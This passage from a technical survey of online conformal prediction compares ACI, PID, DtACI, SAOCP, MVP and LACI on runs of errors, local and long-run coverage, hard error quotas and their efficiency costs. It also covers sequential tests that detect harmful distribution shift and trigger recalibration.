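The integral part adds a correction that depends on the total excess of errors since the start. When the excess reaches a set limit, the correction becomes infinite and the next prediction set includes every possible value. This extends the long-run guarantee to unbounded scores. The limit may grow with time, as long as it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, but a looser limit weakens the guarantee. With the function used in the experiments, the bound shrinks only as 1/log T, so going from 1,000 rounds to a million only halves it.

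In a test of what the integral part adds, quantile tracking ran on Google's share price with a deliberately small step size. Adding the integral part stabilised coverage for most of the series, but coverage began to oscillate towards the end. By then the total of past errors covered so many rounds that recent errors barely changed it.

A scorecaster, a second model that predicts the next score from past data, replaces the derivative part. It can raise the threshold before errors occur, for example at a time of day when forecasts are usually poor. The long-run guarantee holds however bad the scorecaster's predictions are, as long as the integral part can still override them.

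A Transformer that forecast electricity demand in New South Wales was retrained only once a day, and its errors followed a clear daily pattern. Both ACI and the full PID controller had about 90% coverage. With demand scaled from 0 to 1, the median interval was 0.43 wide with ACI and 0.18 with PID, and at least a tenth of ACI's intervals were infinite. PID's scorecaster modelled daily patterns, so this case favoured it.

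Another test used four-week forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in California, with a coverage target of 80%. During one ten-week stretch in the winter of 2020–21, the official forecast intervals missed eight times and the PID intervals three times. The scorecaster had data from all 50 states and could learn from similar errors elsewhere. Part of the improvement came from wider intervals, though. Over the whole period, the PID intervals were 37% wider on average and had 86% coverage, compared with 82% for the official ones.

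If the scores have no predictable pattern, a scorecaster only adds noise, as it did in some tests on Amazon's share price. The controller also has more settings to choose than ACI does. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) therefore combines several controllers with different settings.

### What the operator must provide

All these methods require checking after each round whether the set contained the true answer. If outcomes arrive late, a weaker guarantee is still possible. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) splits the rounds into as many interleaved sequences as there are rounds of delay and applies the proof to each one. With a delay of ten rounds, the bound becomes roughly ten times as large. If some outcomes never arrive, the errors in those rounds are unobservable, and *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data*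 (2026) shows that any guarantee then requires an assumption about which outcomes go missing.

The system must also be able to issue a full set, because a full set stops the level from falling further. Keeping the level inside a fixed range can rule out full sets, and the sum in step 2 of the proof then no longer holds because the limits cut some updates short. *SPLICE* (2026), a method for filling gaps in time series, keeps the level between 0.001 and 0.999 but still states a bound of 99.8/T. Suppose the threshold at level 0.001 is finite, and a shift moves the scores of all true answers above it. With a fixed set of calibration scores, the level then stays at 0.001 and every round is an error.

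Replacing infinite intervals with ones based on the largest score so far also removes the guarantee, as Angelopoulos and colleagues point out in the PID paper. In eight comparisons on Amazon's share price, this version of ACI had about the same coverage as quantile tracking, between 88% and 90%, but its average interval was wider in all eight.

Reversing the rules for levels below 0 and above 1 is an even worse mistake. Jun and Ohn (2026) do this in *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift*, where they describe the prediction set as empty when the level is below 0 and full when it is above 1. A program that followed this description would return an empty set once the level fell below 0. An empty set always misses, so the level would keep falling and every later round would be an error.

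An upper limit on the level, by contrast, is harmless if the operator only wants to avoid too many errors, because it can only make the sets larger. The number of errors still exceeds the target by at most 21. The upper limit prevents the empty sets that ACI otherwise issues to bring a low error rate back up to the target.

The rule can also adjust a deferral threshold if err(t) is 1 when the system answers incorrectly and 0 otherwise. Deferring on every case then replaces the full set. The long-run share of wrong answers among all cases stays at or below α, provided the system can stop answering whenever the level is below 0.

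## Runs of consecutive errors and coverage over short windows

The example of the broken model showed that long-run coverage can be on target even if every prediction set is either full or empty. A method can achieve 90% coverage without looking at the data by issuing the full set with probability 90% and the empty set with probability 10% in each round.

*Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* reveals the flaw in such methods by measuring the coverage gap separately in each round. A full set has 100% coverage, which is 10 percentage points too high, and an empty set has 0%, which is 90 points too low. The average gap is therefore 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 90 = 18 points, although the average coverage is exactly right because the gaps above and below the target cancel out.

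ACI can also produce uninformative sets when the data are difficult. Bastani, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction*, ran ACI on 20 years of stock returns, sorted by nonconformity score instead of date. On most days, its interval covered the whole range.

If a method outputs the empty set exactly every tenth round, its errors are evenly spread, but its sets are no more informative. A method with informative sets may still make all its errors in one long run.

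### The longest run of errors under ACI

ACI issues a full set once its level falls below 0, so every run of errors must end. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, each error lowers the level by γ(1 − α) = 0.0045. If a run begins at the starting level of 0.1, the level is 0.001 after 22 errors, so a 23rd is still possible. That error takes the level to −0.0035, so the next set is full. In general, the longest run starting at level a is a/(γ(1 − α)), rounded up.

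A run of errors can last longer if successes come before it, since each success raises the level by 0.0005. After 400 successes in a row, the level is 0.3 and the run can last 67 rounds. After 1,800, the level is 1 and the run can last 223 rounds. The error rate over those 2,023 rounds would be 11%, close to the target, even though every error came in a single run at the end.

The longest runs of errors require unusual data. The true answers must first fit so well that 1,800 rounds pass without an error, even when the sets are nearly empty. Their scores must then suddenly exceed every score in the calibration set. A run of 23 errors requires only the sudden increase, which could happen if a vendor replaces the model and the new one gives much higher scores.

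The run may be shorter if the calibration set consists of the most recent scores, because the new high scores then raise the threshold too. If every new score exceeds every old one, ACI is certain to make 19 errors with a calibration set of 1,000 scores, but only seven with a set of 100. If each outcome arrives ten rounds late, however, the level starts to fall ten rounds later and the run can last ten rounds longer.

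If errors were independent with a probability of 10%, the longest run in 10,000 rounds would usually be three or four. The chance of a run of five or more would be about 9%, and a run of 23 would practically never happen. Under ACI, 207 successes after a run of 23 errors bring the level back to 0.1, and the next run can begin. An adversary could therefore cause 44 such runs in 10,000 rounds and still leave the overall error rate at about 10%.

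Errors can also cluster without an adversary. Srinivas (2025) points out in *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* that a method designed to produce narrow intervals on average must give up coverage on some days, and that doing so saves the most width on the days when outcomes are hardest to predict.

The same limits apply when ACI adjusts a deferral threshold, where each deferral counts as a success. If the system defers 200 times in a row, the level rises from 0.1 to 0.2, and the system can then give up to 45 consecutive wrong answers instead of 23.

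### Larger steps

A larger step size shortens the runs but makes the level less stable. The last column of the table shows what happens after two errors in a row. If errors are independent, this occurs about once in 100 rounds.

| Step size γ | Longest run from level 0.1 | Longest run from level 1 | Level after two errors, starting from 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 223 | 2,223 | 0.099 |
| 0.005 | 23 | 223 | 0.091 |
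| 0.05 | 3 | 23 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 12 | −0.08 |

With γ = 0.05, two consecutive errors that occur by chance raise ACI's target coverage to 99% for the next round, even though the distribution has not changed. It then takes 18 successes to return the miscoverage level to 0.1. With γ = 0.1, at least the next eight prediction sets include every possible outcome.

A long run without errors is just as disruptive as a run of errors. From any given starting point, the chance of 20 rounds without an error is 12%. With γ = 0.05, such a run raises the level from 0.1 to 0.2, so the next set has a 20% chance of missing the true answer.

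### What ACI guarantees within a window

Local coverage is coverage over a short window of consecutive rounds. Sanchela and Anand (2026), in *Local Matters*, show that for ACI it depends only on how far the level moves during the window. In a window of w rounds,

target coverage − local coverage = (level at the start − level at the end)/(γw).

For example, if the level falls from 0.100 to 0.072 over 24 rounds and γ = 0.005, coverage is 0.028/(0.005 × 24) = 23.3 percentage points below the target. That corresponds to eight errors in 24 rounds.

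This equation is the error count from the proof of ACI's long-run guarantee, applied to a window. It holds for any data, but it guarantees little when the window is short. The level can fall from just above 1 to just below 0, so a window can contain up to 201 more errors than the target number. The operator would need windows of 2,010 rounds to be certain of at least 80% coverage in every window.

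Capping the level at 0.1 improves this considerably. The limit of 21 excess errors then applies to every window, and no run of errors can exceed 23, however long the preceding period with few or no errors. Windows of about 210 rounds are enough for the 80% guarantee. On stable data, the level can fluctuate only below 0.1, so the error rate settles at roughly 9% instead of 10% and the sets are slightly larger.

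### How much variation is due to chance

Even a perfectly calibrated method has poor coverage in some short windows. A 24-round window meets a 90% coverage target only if it contains at most two errors. If errors are independent and occur in each round with 10% probability, only 56% of windows meet the target. An operator who wants 95% of windows to meet it needs an error rate of about 3.5%, even if the errors are independent.

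Local coverage should therefore be compared with what independent errors would produce, as Gibbs and Candès (2023) do in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*. They applied a new version of ACI to the volatility of four stocks and measured coverage over windows of 500 days. The deviations from 90% had almost exactly the same distribution as those of independent errors, so coverage at that window length could hardly be improved. But a 500-day window can easily contain a run of 23 errors, which lowers its coverage by less than five points.

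### Dynamically tuned ACI

The new version, dynamically tuned ACI (DtACI), is designed to react quickly to shifts without always using large steps. In the experiments, it ran eight copies of ACI in parallel, with step sizes from 0.001 to 0.128, and used a weighted average of their levels. After each round, the copies that performed well gain weight. DtACI also redistributes a small share of the total weight equally across the copies, so a step size that has long performed badly can regain weight quickly when conditions change.

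DtACI scores each copy with the pinball loss, which compares the copy's level with the highest level at which the set would still have contained the true answer. If the copy's level is higher, its set misses the answer, and the loss is 0.9 times the difference (for α = 0.1). If the copy's level is lower, its set is larger than necessary, and the loss is 0.1 times the difference. On stable data, a level of 0.1 minimises the average loss.

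The theory bounds the regret, which is how much the method's loss exceeds that of a comparison chosen with hindsight. Regret helps detect uninformative sets. On stable data, a constant level of 0.1 has the same coverage as the random mix of full and empty sets, but its average pinball loss is 0.045, compared with 0.09 for the mix.

Gibbs and Candès prove that DtACI's average regret is small in every window of a length chosen in advance, provided that length is sufficiently long and the ideal level does not move too much. This bounds the pinball loss, not the number of errors, so they need further assumptions to draw conclusions about coverage, for example that small changes in the level cause only small changes in coverage.

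The bound is also very loose. For 500 rounds of stable data, it allows an average regret of about 0.7, whereas a method that always output empty sets would have a regret of about 0.4. The theorem describes how the regret shrinks as windows grow, but it does not rule out a bad window of 500 rounds.

DtACI also gives up part of ACI's long-run guarantee. The proof that its average error rate approaches α requires the method to gradually stop favouring recent data, which would make it slower to adapt. Gibbs and Candès recommend keeping the settings constant and report that the resulting bias was negligible in their examples. The limit of 23 consecutive errors does not carry over to DtACI, because the averaged level no longer moves by a fixed amount after each error.

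In return, DtACI adapted its step size better than AgACI when Gibbs and Candès simulated data with small shifts, then large ones, then small ones again. AgACI, which gives old and recent performance similar importance, was slow to increase its step size when the large shifts began and never reduced it after they ended. DtACI increased its step size for the large shifts and reduced it afterward, although it was slightly less accurate when the data did not shift at all.

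Bastani and colleagues had raised a different objection to ACI, that it might reach 90% coverage by alternating between sets that are much too large and sets that are much too small. To test DtACI for this, Gibbs and Candès grouped the trading days by the level in use. If DtACI were only correcting past mistakes, coverage would be too high at low levels and too low at high ones. Coverage was close to 90% in most groups.

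### Strongly adaptive online conformal prediction

DtACI's theory requires the user to choose one window length in advance. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduces strongly adaptive online conformal prediction (SAOCP), which has a regret bound for windows of every length at once. SAOCP adjusts the score threshold directly and starts a new learner in every round. Each learner's lifetime is proportional to the largest power of two that divides the number of its starting round. For example, a learner that starts in round 8 runs eight times as long as one that starts in round 7, which has the shortest lifetime. Some learners have therefore always seen only recent data, and SAOCP combines the active learners according to their performance.

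Like DtACI, SAOCP bounds the regret on the pinball loss, not the errors in a window. If scores lie between 0 and D, the total regret in any window of k rounds out of T is at most 15D√(k(ln T + 1)). With D = 1, T = 10,000 and k = 100, this bound is about 480, but the total loss over 100 rounds cannot exceed about 90. For the same D and T, the bound is uninformative for windows shorter than roughly 2,800 rounds. Bhatnagar and colleagues also prove a result on coverage in every window, but it assumes that the score distributions are regular and change little within the window.

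Experiments by Bhatnagar and colleagues are more encouraging. They tested the methods on thousands of time series from the M4 forecasting competition, with 120 test rounds per series. For each series, they recorded the largest deviation from 90% coverage, in either direction, over any 20 consecutive rounds. The table shows averages for the 4,227 daily series, with forecasts from Prophet, a widely used model.

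| Method | Overall coverage | Largest deviation over 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Split conformal prediction, updated each round | 59.9% | 61 points |
| DtACI, adjusting the level | 76.7% | 40 points |
| DtACI, adjusting the threshold directly | 86.6% | 21 points |
| SAOCP | 86.7% | 17 points |

Most of the improvement over standard DtACI came from adjusting the threshold directly, not from SAOCP's more elaborate system of learners. When old scores are much lower than new ones, even a high quantile of the old scores may be too low, but a threshold adjusted directly can rise above all of them.

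If errors were independent and occurred at a rate of 10%, the largest deviation in a series of this length would be about 14 points. SAOCP's deviation of 17 points is therefore close to what chance alone would produce. With a different forecasting model on the hourly series, its deviation was 14 points.

### Multivalid prediction

Multivalid prediction (MVP), the method of Bastani and colleagues, bounds coverage instead of regret, but for groups of cases and ranges of the threshold, not for windows of time. It divides the possible thresholds into buckets and records how often the sets in each bucket have missed the true answer. To choose the next threshold, it finds two neighbouring buckets, one with too many errors and one with too few, and picks a value close to the border between them.

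This rules out a mix of empty and full sets, because the empty sets would have 0% coverage in the lowest bucket and the full sets 100% in the highest. Bastani and colleagues prove that the expected coverage error in each bucket shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of rounds that used the bucket. They assume the scores are not too concentrated on single values, which the operator can ensure by adding a little random noise.

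The guarantee also holds within any groups of cases that the operator names beforehand, even if they overlap. In one test, each group contained the trading days whose numbers were multiples of a given number from 1 to 20, and the researchers disturbed the returns differently in each group. MVP kept the right coverage in every group, but ACI did not.

But with 40 buckets and one group, the constants in the theorem make the bound uninformative until a bucket has about 300,000 rounds. Bastani and colleagues suspect that the bound's heavy dependence on the number of buckets comes from their proof, not the method.

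The evidence on how well MVP adapts is mixed. On the sorted stock returns, it followed the rising scores closely while ACI produced trivial intervals. In the experiments of Gibbs and Candès, which used a version of MVP that chooses levels, it hardly reacted to shifts and often did no better than a fixed level. The order of the data may explain the difference. If scores only rise, a threshold that has become too low stays too low, so its old record does no harm. But the old record is misleading when conditions change back and forth, and MVP has no mechanism for discounting it.

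| Method | What it bounds in a time window | Long-run coverage |
|---|---|---|
| ACI | Number of errors, but loosely | Approaches the target for any data |
| DtACI | Regret, for one chosen window length | Approaches the target only if it gradually stops favouring recent data |
| SAOCP | Regret, for all window lengths | Proven for a randomised version, under further conditions |
| MVP | Nothing | Approaches the target in each threshold bucket and named group |

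### Energy forecasts over 24-hour windows

Grid operators plan a day at a time, so they care about coverage over 24 hours. Sanchela and Anand give the example of a neural network, used without ACI, that forecasts a range for wind power each hour. Its intervals contained the true value 90.2% of the time over 1,000 hours (about six weeks), but only 54.7% of the time in a selection of 24-hour windows. The researchers selected those windows to show the problem, so the second figure does not describe a typical day. It does show that coverage can be high on average but much lower on some days. At 54.7% coverage, a day has about 11 misses, so nine such days would account for all 98 misses in the six weeks.

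To improve local coverage, Sanchela and Anand propose locally adaptive conformal inference (LACI). It replaces the latest error in ACI's update with a weighted average of all past errors. A past round gets more weight if it is recent and if coverage over the 24 rounds ending with it was far below the target. It gets no weight if that coverage met the target.

The first test of LACI used simulated data in which the noise suddenly became two to three times as large. Over the next 180 rounds, ACI had coverage between 70% and 72%, and LACI had 86%. However, both methods used a step size of 0.001, which allows ACI to make up to 112 errors in a row from its starting level. A larger step size would also have helped ACI, but the simulation does not include one.

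The main test used nine datasets, six on wind power, two on solar power and one on hydropower. With ACI, 61% of the 24-round windows met the 90% target on average. DtACI and AgACI did about as well, with 59% and 60%, and LACI reached 72%. LACI also had the highest share on all nine datasets when the researchers repeated the test with two other types of neural network.

ACI met the coverage target in 61% of windows. Sanchela and Anand regard this as poor, but independent errors at a rate of 10% would give only 56%. The average shortfall is a better sign of clustering. It measures how far coverage falls below the target, counting windows that meet the target as zero. It was about four percentage points for ACI, compared with 2.5 for independent errors. ACI therefore had no more bad windows than expected by chance, but coverage in those windows fell further below the target.

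LACI's advantage comes at least partly from being more cautious overall. It gives more weight to periods with many errors, so the weighted average overstates the current error rate and lowers the level. In the main test, its overall coverage was 90% to 94%, typically 93%, and its intervals were 4% to 57% wider than ACI's. Independent errors at a rate of 7% would meet the target in 77% of windows, with an average shortfall of about one point. LACI met it in 72%, with an average shortfall of nearly three points, so its errors were still clustered.

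*Local Matters* does not include the obvious comparison, ACI with a stricter target of 7%. Its results for ACI also differ between two tables on five of the nine datasets, so small differences between methods mean little. Sanchela and Anand acknowledge that they have not proved a guarantee for LACI, either within a window or over the long run.

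## What stronger guarantees than a long-run average cost

A long-run error rate can be on target while individual prediction sets are badly calibrated and errors come in long streaks. An operator might therefore want the threshold to be right in every round while the data are stable, and the long-run average to be on target even if they are not. Or the operator might want a hard quota, under which the number of errors by round t never exceeds αt. Two papers from November 2026 work out what a method must sacrifice to meet these demands. In both cases, part of the sacrifice remains even for a method that knows the data distribution exactly.

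### Coverage in every round

Cumulative training-conditional error measures how close a method comes to correct coverage in every round. Training-conditional coverage is the probability of coverage given all the data seen so far, and each round's error is the absolute difference between this probability and 1 − α. The cumulative error is the expected sum of these differences over T rounds.

The mix of full and empty sets showed that a good average does not imply a low cumulative error. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* shows that the converse holds, by proving that the gap in expected long-run coverage is at most the cumulative error divided by T.

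On stable data, split conformal prediction does well by this measure if it recomputes its threshold each round from all past scores. At α = 0.1, its average gap in round t is about 0.24/√t. The gaps add up to about 48 after 10,000 rounds and 480 after a million, so the average over all rounds falls from about 0.5 percentage points to 0.05. ACI with a step size of 0.005 keeps fluctuating, so its average gap stays at about 1.2 points, and its gaps add up to about 120 after 10,000 rounds and 12,000 after a million. But split conformal prediction has no guarantee if the data shift.

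### The phase transition

Gui and colleagues ask how low the cumulative error can be for a method that also meets a long-run guarantee on every possible data stream. After any number of rounds T, the average error rate must be within κT^(−β) of α, where κ is a constant and β, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the gap must shrink. Equivalently, the number of errors must be within κT^(1−β) of αT. With β = 1, this permitted deviation stays constant however long the system runs, which is what ACI guarantees with a fixed step size. With β = 1/2, it grows as √T.

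The benchmark is an ideal predictor built from the true distribution, with coverage of exactly 1 − α in every round. A method and the benchmark disagree in a round if the true answer lies in only one of their sets. When both threshold the same score, the expected number of disagreements equals the cumulative training-conditional error.

For independent data from one distribution, Gui and colleagues prove that the smallest number of disagreements any method can guarantee is of order T^max(1/2, β). Learning the threshold from data already leads to disagreements of order √T, so a promise with β up to 1/2 does not change the rate. When β is larger, the promise determines the rate, and disagreements grow as T^β.

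Even an ideal predictor's error count fluctuates. Its errors behave like independent draws with probability α, so the number of errors in T rounds has a standard deviation of √(α(1 − α)T), or 0.3√T at α = 0.1. After 10,000 rounds, the expected count is 1,000 and the standard deviation is 30. A guarantee with β = 0.3 and κ = 0.5 allows a deviation of about 315 errors and almost never interferes.

Suppose instead that the count must always stay within 10 errors of the target. Under the ideal predictions, the count typically drifts that far in about 1,100 rounds, since 0.3 × √1,100 is about 10. The method must therefore depart from the ideal predictions several times in every such stretch, even though nothing is wrong with them.

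The same reasoning gives the general rate. Leaving out constants, the permitted deviation is T^(1−β), and the ideal count takes T^(2−2β) rounds to drift that far. T rounds contain T^(2β−1) stretches of that length, and each forces about T^(1−β) disagreements, for a total of about T^β.

### Truncated split conformal prediction

A simple method achieves the best possible rate. In each round, truncated split conformal prediction does one of three things:

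1. If an error would push the error count above its upper limit, it issues the full set.
2. If a success would push the count below its lower limit, it issues the empty set.
3. Otherwise, it issues the ordinary split conformal set.

The underlying threshold continues to learn from every score, including those from forced rounds.

ACI can provide the same guarantee with step sizes that shrink as t^(−(1−β)), but its cumulative error grows as T^((1+β)/2). On stable data, the threshold fluctuates around the correct value by an amount proportional to the square root of the step size, and these deviations add up faster than the guarantee requires. The table shows the effect of increasing the number of rounds a hundredfold.

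| β | Permitted deviation in the error count | Cumulative error, truncated split conformal | Cumulative error, ACI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | × 25 | × 10 | × 20 |
| 0.5 | × 10 | × 10 | × 32 |
| 0.7 | × 4 | × 25 | × 50 |
| 1 | unchanged | × 100 | × 100 |

A hundredfold increase in the last row means that the average gap per round never improves.

Gui and colleagues checked the rates in 500 simulated runs of 250,000 rounds each. At β = 0.3, truncation hardly ever changed a prediction. ACI accumulated more error than truncated split conformal prediction at β = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, even though ACI started from exactly the right threshold.

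This optimality holds only for stable data. Suppose β and κ are both 1/2 and the error count is on target after 10,000 rounds, when a shift raises every new score above all the old ones. The count may exceed the target by 50, which allows 55 errors in a row, compared with 23 for ACI with a step size of 0.005 and a level of 0.1. After that, the method mostly issues nine full sets followed by one that misses the true answer. This pattern lasts until about 1,100 rounds after the shift, because the threshold stays within the range of the old scores until new ones make up more than a tenth of the total. After 10,000 new scores, the underlying threshold still misses 20% of the true answers.

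The method's guarantee holds throughout, but its prediction sets are nearly useless. Gui and colleagues leave open how to keep the sets informative under drift without losing the guarantee. Methods that detect drift and restart calibration keep the cumulative error low in that situation, but they have no guarantee for arbitrary data.

Much of the cost comes from limiting the error count on both sides. Gui and colleagues also treat limits with a different exponent on each side, and the smaller exponent determines the rate. An operator who does not mind too few errors can drop the lower limit, and the cost then stays at order √T however tight the upper limit is. Without a lower limit, the count can stay well below the upper limit once it has drifted there, so it needs correcting less and less often.

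The guarantees above ignore the size of the sets, except that full sets are uninformative. Srinivas compares a method's average interval length with that of the shortest fixed interval that achieves the target coverage in hindsight. On exchangeable data, a method can match that length while its coverage approaches the target. But a method that keeps its average length within a constant factor of this benchmark on every sequence must exceed the target number of errors by a multiplicative factor on some stable sequences.

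More data does not remove this factor. Srinivas's algorithm for arbitrary sequences shows how the extra errors arise. It keeps an interval until that interval has missed more than αT of the past outcomes, then switches to a wider one, so each change of scale can add another αT errors.

### A hard quota on errors

An upper limit on errors can also apply from the first round. *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (Liu, 2026) requires the total number of errors after every round t to be at most αt, rounded down, whatever the data.

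In Liu's example, a system on an inspection line lists the possible faults of each part, and staff prepare tools for every fault on the list. Inspection reveals the true fault before the next part arrives, and a fault missing from the list needs immediate correction. Staff start with no budget for corrections and receive one unit just before every tenth part. They can save unused units but cannot borrow future ones. At any point, the budget therefore covers at most one omission for every ten parts so far, so an omission at part 5 exceeds it even if the average is good later on.

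With α = 0.1, the first nine prediction sets must be full. A predictor with a 10% error probability in every round would have a 61% chance (1 − 0.9⁹) of exceeding the quota within those nine rounds. The chance that it stays within the quota for T rounds shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T.

The simplest way to enforce the quota is to issue the full set whenever another error would break it. This works with any prediction method and any data, but it makes the sets larger. Liu measures the total extra size relative to the most efficient predictor with error probability α and no quota. The smallest possible total depends on when one measures it.

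| Measure of extra set size | Order of the smallest possible price | Growth from 1,000 to 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total at a final round known in advance | log T | × 2 |
| Largest expected total at any round up to T | T^(1/3) | × 10 |
| Expected value of the largest total in each run, found in hindsight | √T | × 32 |

The cube root comes from a trade-off in how much unused quota to hold in reserve. Each unused unit is an error the method could have allowed in exchange for smaller sets, so holding L units adds a loss proportional to L. With a smaller reserve, the method has to vary its error probability more to stay within the limits. Under Liu's assumptions, this variation adds a loss of about 1/L² per round. Over T rounds, the total loss, L + T/L², is smallest when L is of order T^(1/3).

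If the final round is known in advance, a method can use its whole quota by then, which lowers the penalty at that round to log T. Liu proves that such a method must have a much higher expected penalty earlier on, of order at least √(T/log T). The penalty is higher still when measured at the worst round of each run, chosen in hindsight, because that choice picks up chance fluctuations that average out in expected totals.

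These rates give little indication of how large the totals are for practical numbers of rounds. In a simulation with outcomes between 0 and 1, the most efficient interval without a quota was 0.88 long. Over 16,380 rounds, Barrier, the method that achieves the cube-root rate, had a largest expected total of 18.9, or about 0.13% of the total interval length. The best possible value was about 5.7, and guarded ACI reached 10.2 with a step size tuned for that number of rounds.

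Liu also compared the methods on California house prices in random order, so there was no shift. ACI with a step size of 0.005 finished with an error rate of 10.0% but broke the quota in all 320 runs of 5,160 rounds. The largest excess in a run averaged about eight errors and never exceeded 12. Adding the guard removed every violation and made the intervals 2.9% longer with one prediction model and 4.1% longer with the other. Barrier also met the quota, with intervals 1.5% and 2.2% longer than unguarded ACI's.

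### How long a run the quota permits

A hard quota still allows long runs of errors once unused quota has built up. After t predictions, the unused quota G is αt minus the number of errors so far, and the next ⌊G/(1 − α)⌋ predictions can all be wrong.

Suppose the inspection system lists the true fault for each of the first 1,000 parts, which leaves 100 unused units in the budget. It can then omit the true fault for the next 111 parts in a row, because the budget gains another 11 units during that run. The system has then made 111 omissions in 1,111 parts and has met the quota after every part. With a starting level of 0.1 and a step size of 0.005, ACI would permit a run of 134 errors after the same 1,000 successes, so the hard quota shortens the run by only 23.

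Barrier permits much shorter runs of errors because it keeps the unused quota below 4 + T^(1/3) after T rounds, with the cube root rounded up. After 1,000 rounds the unused quota is below 14 units, so at most 15 errors can occur in a row. However, Barrier does this partly by issuing empty sets when the unused quota gets large. These sets count as size zero, which lowers the average set size, but on an inspection line they would be deliberate omissions.

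Letting unused quota expire avoids such deliberate errors. If the reserve cannot exceed five units, at most five errors can occur in a row, and any window of w rounds contains at most 5 + 0.1w errors. This works like capping ACI's level at 0.1, and it also produces more full sets, because quota saved during a long good period can no longer cover errors in a later bad one.

### Choosing a guarantee

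The long-run guarantee and the hard error quota hold for any data, provided that outcomes arrive before the next prediction and the system can always issue a full set. But both papers derive the rates of efficiency loss for independent data from one distribution, with a fixed score and no ties. Liu also assumes that thresholds on the score give the most efficient sets at the target error rate, and could not verify this for the house prices. A method that must work on every data stream must also work on stable ones, so the possibility of drift cannot lower its worst-case loss of efficiency.

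If errors are easy to correct and the data are usually stable, a guarantee with β = 1/2 preserves the accuracy of split conformal prediction. But the number of errors it allows above the target keeps growing. With κ = 1/2, it is 50 after 10,000 rounds and 500 after a million, whereas ACI with a step size of 0.005 never exceeds the target by more than 21 errors. A hard quota suits cases in which each error uses up a resource that accumulates at a fixed rate. If several errors close together do more harm than the same number spread out, the operator needs an expiring quota or another limit that applies to short windows.

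A hard quota requires more full sets at the start when outcomes arrive late. Liu handles a delay of d rounds by running d + 1 interleaved copies of the method, each with its own quota. With a delay of ten rounds and α = 0.1, each of the 11 copies must start with nine full sets, so the first 99 sets are full.

A hard quota can also limit the wrong answers of a system that defers instead of outputting the full set. The quota allows one wrong answer for every ten cases, including deferred ones, so the system defers the first nine. It could therefore meet the quota by deferring nine of every ten cases and answering the tenth wrongly.

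A hard quota on selective risk would rule this out, but a system under such a quota could never start. Its first answer might be wrong, which would put the error rate among answered cases at 100%, and deferring first would not make room for an error because deferred cases do not count toward that rate. The operator would have to allow some errors at the start, and if the system used them all up, it would have to defer every later case.

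## Sequential tests that trigger recalibration

Adaptive conformal inference moves the threshold after every outcome, even when an error was due to chance. The operator can instead recalibrate only when there is good evidence that the threshold no longer works. This requires a test that can run continuously without a growing risk of false alarms.

### Why daily testing ends in a false alarm

An ordinary statistical test has a fixed false-alarm probability, say 5%, when run once on a sample of a size chosen in advance. But a monitoring team runs the test repeatedly. If the team tests each day's new cases at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%, even if the error rate never changes.

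Pooling all the data since deployment only delays the problem. The observed error rate fluctuates around the true one, and the gap, measured in standard errors, eventually exceeds any fixed limit. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated this with a standard lower confidence bound designed to fail 10% of the time. The bound failed at that rate when they checked it once, but when they kept rechecking it up to 1,000 observations, the share of runs with at least one failure soon rose well above 10%.

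A simple correction divides the 10% among the checks, with half for the first, a quarter for the second and so on. Later checks get so little that more data no longer narrow the margin. With a check every 25 observations, the margin in this simulation levels off at about 12 percentage points, so the test would never detect a smaller rise. Shares proportional to 1/i² for the i-th check avoid this, but the margins were still clearly wider than those of a method built for continuous monitoring.

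### Confidence sequences and test martingales

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each observation, with a probability of at least, say, 95% that all of them contain the true value. An ordinary 95% interval has this probability only at a single time chosen in advance. With a confidence sequence, the operator can look as often as they like and stop at any time.

The intervals are wider in return. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, give an explicit formula for normally distributed data. Adapted to errors recorded as 0 or 1, it implies that the observed error rate after t outcomes never exceeds the true one by more than

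0.85 × √[(ln ln 2t + 0.72 ln(5.2/δ))/t],

except with probability δ. For δ = 0.05 and 1,000 outcomes, this margin is 6.2 percentage points. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for a single check, gives 3.9.

A test martingale measures evidence against a claim as the balance of a gambler who bets against it. Suppose the claim is that the error rate is at most 15%, and each error multiplies the balance by 1.33 while each success multiplies it by 0.94. At an error rate of exactly 15%, the average multiple is 0.15 × 1.33 + 0.85 × 0.94 ≈ 1, so the game is fair, and at lower rates the gambler loses on average. If the claim is true, Ville's inequality bounds the chance that the balance ever reaches 20 times its starting value by 1/20, so an alarm at that point has a false-alarm probability of at most 5%, however long the test runs.

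### Harmful and benign shift

Many changes in the data do not call for recalibration. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) gives an example from US census data. A model that predicts incomes had an error rate of 17.1% in California. The average inputs in Washington, DC, and South Dakota differed from California's by similar amounts, but the error rate fell to 14.9% in DC and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota. A test for any change in the inputs could sound an alarm in both places.

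Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore test for harmful shift, a change that raises the error rate beyond a stated tolerance:

1. Use labelled cases from before deployment to compute an upper confidence bound on the original error rate.
2. As outcomes arrive, keep updating a lower bound on the average error rate since deployment, taken from a confidence sequence.
3. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

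When no harmful shift has occurred, the test can raise an alarm only if one of its two bounds is wrong. If each bound fails with probability at most 2.5%, the false-alarm probability is at most 5%, whatever the type of shift. The test works for any loss with a limited range, so it can track how often prediction sets miss the true answer or how often the system answers wrongly.

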